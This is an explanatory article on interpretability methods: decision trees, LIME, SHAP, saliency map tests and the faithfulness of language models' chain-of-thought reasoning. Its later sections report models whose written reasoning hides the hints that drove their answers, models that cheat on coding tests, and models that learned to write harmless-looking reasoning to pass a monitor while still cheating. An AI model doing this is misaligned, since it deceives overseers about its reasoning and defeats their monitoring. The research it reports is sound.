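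The researchers used VIPER to produce a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of Pong. Each end point of the tree covers a known range of situations and gives a fixed action, so a program can check every possible case if developers also have equations for how the ball and paddle move. The researchers also proved that another tree would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. In both tasks, the tree performed as well as the original network.

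In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) tested whether trees can still match networks on harder tasks. They copied networks into trees, then trained some of the trees further by reinforcement learning. To make this possible, they temporarily replaced each yes-or-no question with a gradual one, so the training program could make small adjustments. The table gives average rewards over three runs.

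| Simulated task | Network | Copied tree | Copied tree after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 191.4 | 191.3 | 195.4 |
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 292.4 | 275.3 | 298.2 |
| Landing in wind with unreliable controls | 269.6 | 125.1 | 258.7 |

Copying alone worked well on the first three tasks but lost more than half the reward on the last one. Further training recovered most of the loss. For the ordinary landing task, the network has 4,866 parameters and the copied tree has 38. The tree has only one decision point, but each of its two end points contains formulas that turn eight readings, such as position and speed, into two engine settings. It is small enough to read, though less simple than a tree whose end points are just actions.

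Hirota and colleagues also trained trees to show their next ten actions, so that a person could see the plan and intervene. They simulated each plan to check whether it would lead to a crash. In 96 windy test landings, the simulations predicted 15 of the 17 crashes but also gave false alarms for 29 of the 79 safe landings. Such a check can give useful warnings, but unlike the VIPER results, it does not prove that the system is safe.

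All of these tasks give the tree a few meaningful measurements. A tree given camera images would have the same problem with pixels as any other tree, unless another network first turned the images into measurements, and that network would be hard to read. A proof about a tree also applies only to that tree, so developers who verify the tree but keep using the network it was copied from have no guarantee about what the network will do.

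## Can a second method explain a black box after the fact?

Organisations that keep using a black-box model often add a second method to explain its decisions. Some only run the model on altered inputs and record the outputs, while others also use its weights. Either way, someone has to test whether the explanation describes the model accurately.

### A simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME approximates a black box with a simple model that only needs to be accurate near the case being explained.

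It first breaks the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of similar pixels in a photograph or facts about an applicant. It then makes many copies with some parts removed, for instance by greying out patches, and runs the black box on each copy. Finally, it fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's output for the copy z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of parts that g can use.

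Suppose a lender's black box gives scores out of 100, and an applicant with savings and a steady income scores 90. Each of these two facts can be kept or removed, so there are only four possible copies of the application, and LIME can try them all. Suppose also that each removed fact halves a copy's weight.

| Steady income | Savings | Black box score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
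| Yes | Yes | 90 | 1 | 88 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 1/2 | 54 |
| No | Yes | 32 | 1/2 | 36 |
| No | No | 10 | 1/4 | 2 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 2 and adds 52 points for a steady income and 34 for savings, so LIME would present income as the more important reason. This model matches none of the four scores exactly. No linear model could match all four, because the black box adds 40 points for a steady income if the person has no savings and 58 if they do.

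With more parts there are too many copies to try, so LIME takes a random sample, and a different sample may give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a label that no selection of patches could explain.

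### Sharing credit among features

Shapley values come from game theory. They divide a model's output among its features according to how much each one adds. That amount can depend on which other features the model already has, so the method averages over every order in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes feature i. Here n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

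For the applicant who scored 90, steady income and savings can be added in two orders. Income adds 40 points if it comes first and 58 if it comes after savings, so its Shapley value is the average, 49. Savings add 22 points if they come first and 40 if they come after income, so their value is 31. The two values add up to 80, the difference between 90 and the score of 10 for an applicant with neither.

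Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a version called SHAP. They proved that among explanations that give each feature a contribution and add them up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions and a base value add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. The LIME example lacks the first property, since its simple model gives 88 to an applicant who scored 90. With different weights, LIME's calculation would return the Shapley values.

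The proof doesn't define what it means for a feature to be missing, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this choice matters. In the example, treating savings as missing meant assuming the person had none. Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the model's average output among cases that share the known values. Suppose a model uses only income, scoring people 90 with a steady income and 10 without. Half of applicants have a steady income, and the same half have savings. Knowing that someone has savings then raises the expected score from 50 to 90, just as knowing that they have a steady income would. For an applicant with both, each feature gets 20 points of credit, even though the model never uses savings.

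To simplify the calculation, Lundberg and Lee allow analysts to treat the features as independent and fill in missing values from other people's records. Income then gets 40 points and savings get none, which describes this model better. But the calculation now includes people with savings and no income, who don't exist in the data, and a trained model may behave oddly on cases unlike those it was trained on.

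### Heat maps

The simplest heat maps use the gradient, which measures how quickly a model's output changes when one pixel changes slightly.

A gradient can be correct and still mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a larger change. The small loan network described earlier gives a score of 18 to an applicant who has savings but no steady income and has missed a payment. The gradient for income is −6, because a slight increase in income leaves the first hidden unit at zero and lowers the second. Yet giving the applicant a steady income switches the first unit on and raises the score to 21, which is enough for approval.

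*Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

For the newly approved applicant, with a baseline of all zeros, it gives 12 points to income, none to the payment record and 9 to savings. Shapley values with the same baseline give 10.5 each to income and savings. Both methods account for all 21 points but divide them differently, so a correct total doesn't show that the division is right.

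Rudin objects that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how it uses it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

### A readable copy of the whole model

An analyst can also build a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the black box on all inputs. The analyst runs the black box on many cases, records its outputs and trains a small tree or linear model to predict them. The developers in the last section copied trees from networks to use in their place, but with a surrogate, the black box still makes the decisions.

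Rudin's main example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting rearrest. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores depend nonlinearly on age, for example, and age correlates with race, then race could improve the linear model's predictions without being an input to COMPAS. The linear model was therefore weak evidence about which features COMPAS uses, though this doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

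### Wolves, huskies and snow

These methods have helped people find faults. Heat maps showed that the horse classifier relied on copyright tags. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could help people notice a similar shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

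The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

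| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from having more time to think. The researchers also knew the classifier was bad. The experiment therefore shows that LIME can reveal an obvious shortcut, but not how often it would miss one or suggest one that isn't there.

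In the same paper, a text classifier sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new collection of religious and atheist websites. A version trained without many of the misleading words was less accurate on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the websites. Crowd workers with no machine learning expertise also improved the classifier by reading LIME's explanations and choosing words to remove.

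### Heat maps from scrambled networks

A heat map of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what the pictures show, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

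Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. People may find such a map convincing because it traces the object they expected to matter.

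Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels integrated gradients marked as counting for or against the label, but the outline of the bird in one picture remained visible in the map. An analyst who only looked at the map could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the task. In pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Researchers still use the original test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. However, the test is easy to pass, since even a program that used the weights only to place dots at random would do so.

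### What an attribution leaves open

An attribution is a number that an explanation gives to a feature. Someone refused a loan may want to use attributions to decide what to change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that using attributions this way can fail to improve on guessing if the method is complete and linear. *Complete* means the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. *Linear* means that if the features don't interact, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

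A model with one feature shows how completeness causes the problem. Suppose two models give a score of 40 at a baseline income of zero and 60 at an applicant's income of 30,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 20 for both. But near 30,000, the first model's score may be rising with income while the second's is falling, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help. Even an attribution of zero doesn't show that income has no effect, since the score could rise and then return to its starting value.

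The theorem covers model classes flexible enough to contain such pairs, including neural networks of reasonable size. It rules out any way of reading the attributions that works for every model in the class, but SHAP may still be informative about a particular one. Attributions identify the effects in linear models, and plain gradients are reliable for very small changes. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

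Dishonest developers can also design models that produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, yet standard LIME and SHAP explanations made them look harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but a regulator should not accept a reassuring explanation from a lender as proof that its model is fair.

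### Evaluations from 2026

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models with different random seeds and checked whether SHAP still ranked the features in the same order. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 retrained versions, SHAP can rank each feature first about half the time.

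This preprint comes from independent researchers, so others should confirm the figure. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may produce a model that really does rely more on debt than on income, so the instability doesn't mean that SHAP is wrong about any one model. They recommend averaging each feature's SHAP importance across at least 25 models and reporting ties. Averaging gives a more stable account of the data, but a borrower refused by one model needs to know what that model used.

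Other researchers have trained models whose reasons they know, so they can check explanations against those reasons. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of the same design to answer questions about coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One network had to take position into account. The other trained on pictures where counting all the red squares always gave the right answer. This second network scored 100% on pictures like these and 49% on pictures where the shortcut failed.

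A good explanation method should have given clearly different results for the two networks. MultiViz put about 44% of its highlighting on the relevant objects for both. MultiSHAP, which uses Shapley values, put 61.6% on them for the network that used position and 68.9% for the one that used the shortcut. Belsare and colleagues also criticise MultiSHAP for highlighting red squares that were in the wrong place. This is less convincing, because a network that uses position presumably has to examine those squares to rule them out.

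Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) had more success with sound recordings. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, they trained classifiers on recordings where the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut. The flowing-liquid classifier, for example, had a recall of 0.847 on recordings that also contained female speech and 0.579 on recordings without it.

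To explain a decision, the researchers silenced different combinations of 100-millisecond segments and trained a random forest to predict the classifier's output from which segments remained. They then kept only the most important tenth of each recording. Six audio-language models described what was left, and the researchers kept the descriptions of each class that at least three models agreed on. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, it produced only "continuous sound". It correctly did not report clocks as a shortcut for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use them. Five pairs of sounds is a small test, but the method combines explanations from 30 recordings per class, which may make it less sensitive to errors in any one explanation.

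### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong on some inputs. If a simple explanation agreed with the model on every input, the organisation could use it instead and wouldn't need the black box. A copy that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether her case is one of them.

In the LIME example, this could hurt the applicant. Suppose the lender approves scores of 52 or more. According to the simple model, she would still score 54 without her savings, so she might think she could spend them and still qualify. But the black box would score her 50, and the lender would refuse her.

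The argument is strong against surrogates meant to reproduce a whole model, but it doesn't apply to narrower statements about the model. A statement such as "Every applicant with a steady income and savings is approved" is much simpler than a large network but can be exactly true of it, though it is hard to prove.

An approximation can also be useful despite its mistakes if someone measures them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well LIME's simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In the loan example, the weighted average error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 4 points. A user who knew this would see that a predicted score of 54 is too close to the threshold of 52 to rely on.

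### Measuring an explanation's accuracy

The analyst first has to decide which cases the explanation should cover, since an explanation that works for one applicant may fail for others. The analyst then runs the black box and the explanation on cases that were not used to fit the explanation. If the two agree on 90% of 1,000 random cases, the true rate of agreement is probably within about two percentage points of 90%.

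Even a high rate of agreement can mean very little. If a lender's model refuses 90% of applicants, the explanation "everyone is refused" matches the model's decisions 90% of the time. The analyst should therefore report agreement separately for approvals, refusals, cases near the threshold, and any groups the decisions might treat unfairly.

Agreement on outputs doesn't show that an explanation identifies the right features, as the dispute over COMPAS illustrates. Researchers can test an explanation method on models whose features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with readable classifiers that used at most ten words from any review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. That result is encouraging, but the method may do worse on a large network.

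The analyst can also test the feature named in an explanation directly on the black box. If the feature is a watermark, the analyst can add and remove it in many pictures and see whether the classifier's answers change. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated tests like this can outperform complex attribution methods once the question is clearly defined. Explanations are still useful for suggesting which features to test, and checking a wrong suggestion takes only a few extra runs of the model.

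Clearing a model of suspicion is much harder. If LIME never highlights race, the model may not use it, or LIME may have missed it. Changing only the recorded race in thousands of files can prove that the model uses race but not that it never does, and the search for pairs of applicants who differ only in gender has the same limit. The model could also be using postcodes as a proxy for race.

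## Does a language model's written reasoning show why it answered?

A language model can give its own account of a decision, without a separate explanation method. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Users can get one by asking a model to think step by step. Developers also train *reasoning models* to write long chains, often by rewarding correct final answers.

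A chain of thought has steps and a conclusion, like a path through a decision tree, and many researchers use it the same way, as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on the subject. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers build a method or safety argument that would fail if the chain of thought did not reflect the model's actual reasoning. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did so.

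### Carrying, accompanying or justifying an answer

The path an input takes through a decision tree is the tree's computation, whereas a chain of thought is text that a language model generates and then takes as input. The model produces each token by a pass through its layers, and the arithmetic in those layers does not appear in the text. The text can therefore relate to the answer in several ways.

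Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

This text may *carry* the computation, if the model could not reach 30 without first writing down 13 and reading it back. It may only *accompany* the computation, since this triangle is common in textbooks and the model may have memorised the answer. The text would look the same in both cases. It may also *justify* an answer that came from elsewhere. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy the 32 and present it as the result of its own steps.

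Sometimes a model's written reasoning is visibly incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes 16 for the third side of a triangle and later uses 13 without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps would give 33, so the 13 must have come from a computation the model didn't write down.

### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues propose four requirements for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation:

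- *Causal relevance:* each step makes a difference. If a tester can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence:* the answer results from the written reasoning and not from something else, such as a total planted in the prompt.
- *Completeness:* the text includes every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation.
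- *Soundness:* the steps meet the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

Barez and colleagues say soundness is not strictly required, since a model may reason badly, but they also call all four requirements, including soundness, jointly necessary. An explanation can be faithful even when the reasoning it describes is bad, so soundness is better treated as a separate question.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define three properties mathematically and leave out soundness. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer.

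Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low

Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Necessity: changing C changes A

H(A | C) is a reader's remaining uncertainty about the answer after reading the text. I(P; A | C) is how much the prompt would still help that reader predict the answer. This version of completeness is weaker than the one Barez and colleagues propose. For example, if the text ends with "so the perimeter is 32 cm", a reader can predict the answer perfectly, so both quantities are zero even though the text never mentions that the total came from the prompt.

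### Planting a hint

In the most common test, a tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Barez and colleagues describe an early test from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for a new question even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put suggested answers into prompts for two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time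 and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Newer results are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. Five kinds of written hint changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not reliably predict its rate.

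Young also classified the same cases a second way, by searching the texts for telltale phrases and then having a panel of three language models classify any texts without a match.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
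| Data tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows how much the result depends on the classifier. The phrase search counted any text with a phrase such as "professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A text that mentioned the professor's opinion but argued for the same option on other grounds could be counted by the search and not by Claude Sonnet 4.

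Acknowledgment rates for DeepSeek-R1 also differ between studies. Chen and colleagues found 39%, another study that Barez and colleagues cite found 59%, and Young found 74.8%. Young suggests that his rate was higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have been updated. The rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so the rise from 39% to 74.8% doesn't show progress.

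Even at 89.9%, about one influenced answer in ten comes with reasoning that doesn't acknowledge the hint, and a user can't tell which ones. The test also covers only influences that someone thought to plant. As Barez and colleagues point out, reasoning that mentions the hint may still contain other steps that had no effect on the answer.

### Reasoning text and visible answers

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user, which may include a short explanation. Young compared the two in a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), using 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

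OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme example. It used such words in its reasoning in 93% of 819 cases, but never in its visible answers. Someone who read only those answers would have seen no sign that a hint was involved.

These figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching. Keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can easily appear in a long text for unrelated reasons, and a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable" would not match. The difference between reasoning and answers is still large enough to matter when an organisation decides which text to keep for an audit.

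### When the text omits the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. One that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

The researchers repeated the usual test on three small models. In every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the answers influenced by the hint came with text that did not mention it. The researchers then replaced each of those texts with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many combinations and for as many as 60% in one.

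Another method alters the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time and check whether its answer changes. For one of the three models, at least half of the reasoning texts that could be tested this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

These results are compatible with the hint tests because replacing the text tests whether the answer depends on it, while a hint test checks whether the text mentions one particular influence on the answer. A model might read that a professor favours option B, write three arguments for B without mentioning the professor, and then choose B because of those arguments. The arguments would be real causes of the answer, but a reader would not learn that the model would have argued for a different option without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava report evidence that hints can act through the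 text in this way.

In their other experiment, the researchers tested whether a model would mention the hint if it answered the same question many times. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this probability was close to 90% with 16 responses. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and it hardly rose with more responses for hints hidden in data tags or in marks beside the answers.

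The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each response had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in 16 responses would be

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

The experiment shows that the model is able to mention the hint, but someone who asks a question once gets one response.

### Altering a step

Testers can also change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explained why the square root of 144 is 12. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12. It may have memorised the fact, or another part of the network may have compensated for the missing step.

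Jia and Mu (2026) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In arithmetic problems they changed a number or an operation, and in other questions they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google.

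| Questions | Accuracy before any changes | Wrong answers after a step was altered |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The altered step rarely led to a wrong answer on questions that were easy for the model, but often did on hard ones. The kind of alteration doesn't explain this difference. False statements in the school mathematics problems led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. A second model showed the same pattern. In a third, which had been trained on a reasoning model's outputs, altered steps led to wrong answers less often and difficulty made less difference.

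If researchers insert a false statement into a model's written reasoning and the model then answers wrongly, this shows that the text can change the model's answer. It doesn't show that the original text influenced the first answer, because a model that is unsure of a fact may follow a confident false statement even if its own reasoning had little effect.

A right answer is also ambiguous. The model may have ignored the altered step, which suggests that the text was unnecessary, or it may have read the step and corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model to judge which had happened when the altered step did not lead to a wrong answer. The judge classified between 4% and 89% of these cases as ignoring the step, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other much more closely, and they often saw no correction where the judge had reported one.

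Another problem with altered text, which Barez and colleagues mention, is that it may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model may behave oddly for that reason alone.

### Resampling a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid artificial text by letting the model write its own alternatives. To measure one step, they cut the chain of thought just before it, have the model finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They do the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is

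chance of the original answer after the step − chance before the step

In one response to a competition geometry problem, the model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and added that it would check again. This step had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. Later the model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. With 50 repetitions, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the 42-point rise is unlikely to be random variation.

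Both steps look like routine self-checking. Du and colleagues tested whether a reader could tell such steps apart by asking language models to rate each step's importance from the text alone. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, and only about 2% of steps did. Because the measurements contain some random error, even a perfect judge could not get a perfect score. The best judge got about a ninth of the highest score possible given that error on one set of problems, and about a sixth on another.

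Training judges on measured examples helped mainly when the model's final answer was wrong. On problems like those in training, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right. The judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the model often produced them suddenly in its last step, which is an easy cue to spot.

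A step can score zero even if the answer depends on it. Suppose a model always works out the same intermediate value before answering. If the tester removes that step, the model will write it again, so the chance of reaching the answer doesn't change. Resampling measures whether a step changed the course of a response, but doesn't test whether the response could do without it.

The method can also show when an answer was settled from the start. Du and colleagues gave a very small model 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses had at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In one of their examples, the chance of the final answer was near 100% throughout, so the reasoning did not make it more likely.

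### When a model needs the text

If a problem is too hard for a model to solve in its internal layers alone, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Several researchers cited by Barez and colleagues argue that the text is then part of the computation. Two results support this view. Jia and Mu found that altering steps had more effect on harder questions, and Du and colleagues found that responses to harder mathematics problems were more likely to contain a consequential step.

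This matters for monitoring, where a person or another model reads the reasoning to look for misconduct. A harmful plan with many steps may be hard for a model to carry out without writing some of them down. Barez and colleagues cite work in which monitors caught models cheating on programming tasks by reading their chains of thought. Incomplete reasoning can still expose misconduct if it contains some evidence of the plan, but finding no evidence there doesn't rule misconduct out.

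Jia and Mu are more pessimistic. They argue that on easy tasks the model ignores its written reasoning, so a monitor learns nothing from it, and that on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. The claim about hard tasks seems weaker, because a monitor could often read the faulty step before anyone acts on the answer.

An unfaithful text can also be useful for checking an answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that makes a correct diagnosis by matching similar cases in its training data and then gives textbook reasons for it. A doctor could use those reasons to verify the diagnosis. But the doctor would not learn that the model relies on resemblance, which might fail for the next patient. (Researchers who traced a network's internal steps during simple addition found a similar mismatch with the method the model described.)

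### Changing the stated reason

As with other explanations, a tester can change the factor given as decisive in a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. The tester should run the model several times because its answers may vary. For example, a language model might advise against a loan and give a missed payment as the reason. If it advises approval after the tester removes the missed payment from the file, the payment did make a difference.

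If the advice stays the same, the stated reason may be false, or there may have been more than one reason to refuse. Under the two-out-of-three loan rule described earlier, an applicant with no steady income and no savings would still be refused if the tester removed the missed payment, even though the missed payment and the lack of income were together enough for a refusal. The tester would need to try other changes, such as removing the missed payment and adding savings at the same time.

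A more demanding test is whether the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, a person who has read a model's reasoning for choosing the *most* reactive metal in a list might try to predict which metal it would call the *least* reactive. If the reasoning reflects how the model handles such questions, it should make the prediction easier.

### Training for faithful reasoning

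Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this prediction test into a training method. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The program adds a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and runs the model with and without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue and the reasoning and answer that the first model gave. It then predicts the first model's answer without the cue.
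3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it. It has up to ten attempts to produce a text that leads to the right prediction.
4. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The text must also not blame the cue when it had no effect. This makes ordinary accuracy a poor measure of success. The cues used in training changed 35% of one model's answers on a general knowledge test, so a monitor that never reported any influence would be right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts instead use

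score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

A monitor that never reports influence scores zero because it detects no influenced answers. Training raised the score by about 35 points and worked better than instructing the model to be faithful or to reason longer. Having the model rewrite its misleading texts was about five times as efficient as using reinforcement learning alone.

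The gains were much smaller for questions without planted cues. When Hase and Potts had a language model write variations on ordinary questions, training improved the simulator's accuracy on these by only about 2 points. The training had included cues that argued for an option, but the benefit did not extend to cues that argued against one. The model may therefore have learned mainly to report a certain kind of cue, and less about describing its reasoning in general.

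The model's explanations could become more faithful without its reasons getting better. Hase and Potts note that a trained model may defer to supposed professors as much as before. Training rewards it for accurately reporting the professor's influence, whether or not it should have deferred.

Jia, Benton and Easley change how the model learns rather than what it is rewarded for. In one version, training blocks the direct connections from the prompt to the answer during weight updates, so the model learns to rely on information that passes through the chain of thought. One task was to repair faulty programs. A model could cheat by writing a table of the outputs the visible tests expected, while its reasoning described a genuine search for the bug. The researchers report that their methods made such cheating more visible in the written reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely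 to follow wrong hints.

They measure these changes by how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning text. They tested this measure on two models that acknowledged hints 89.4% and 54.3% of the time, and it ranked them in the expected order. Another measure, which hides the reasoning text and records how much the answer changes, ranked them in the reverse order. Because the comparison included only two models, the first measure still needs wider testing.

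The choice of reward can also make the text less informative. In a 2025 experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, Bowen Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat. Hase and Potts's method should be less vulnerable to this because its reward depends on whether the text leads to a correct prediction of what the model does on another question. Harmless-looking text gets no reward if the prediction is wrong.

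## Can a stated reason be checked against the inside of a network?

A model may reach an answer by a memorised shortcut and still write a coherent derivation. Barez and colleagues say that only a test with access to the model's internals can detect this. In such a test, researchers treat the stated reason as a claim about the network's internal steps. They look for those steps, change one of them, and see whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

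### Finding, tracing and changing internal steps

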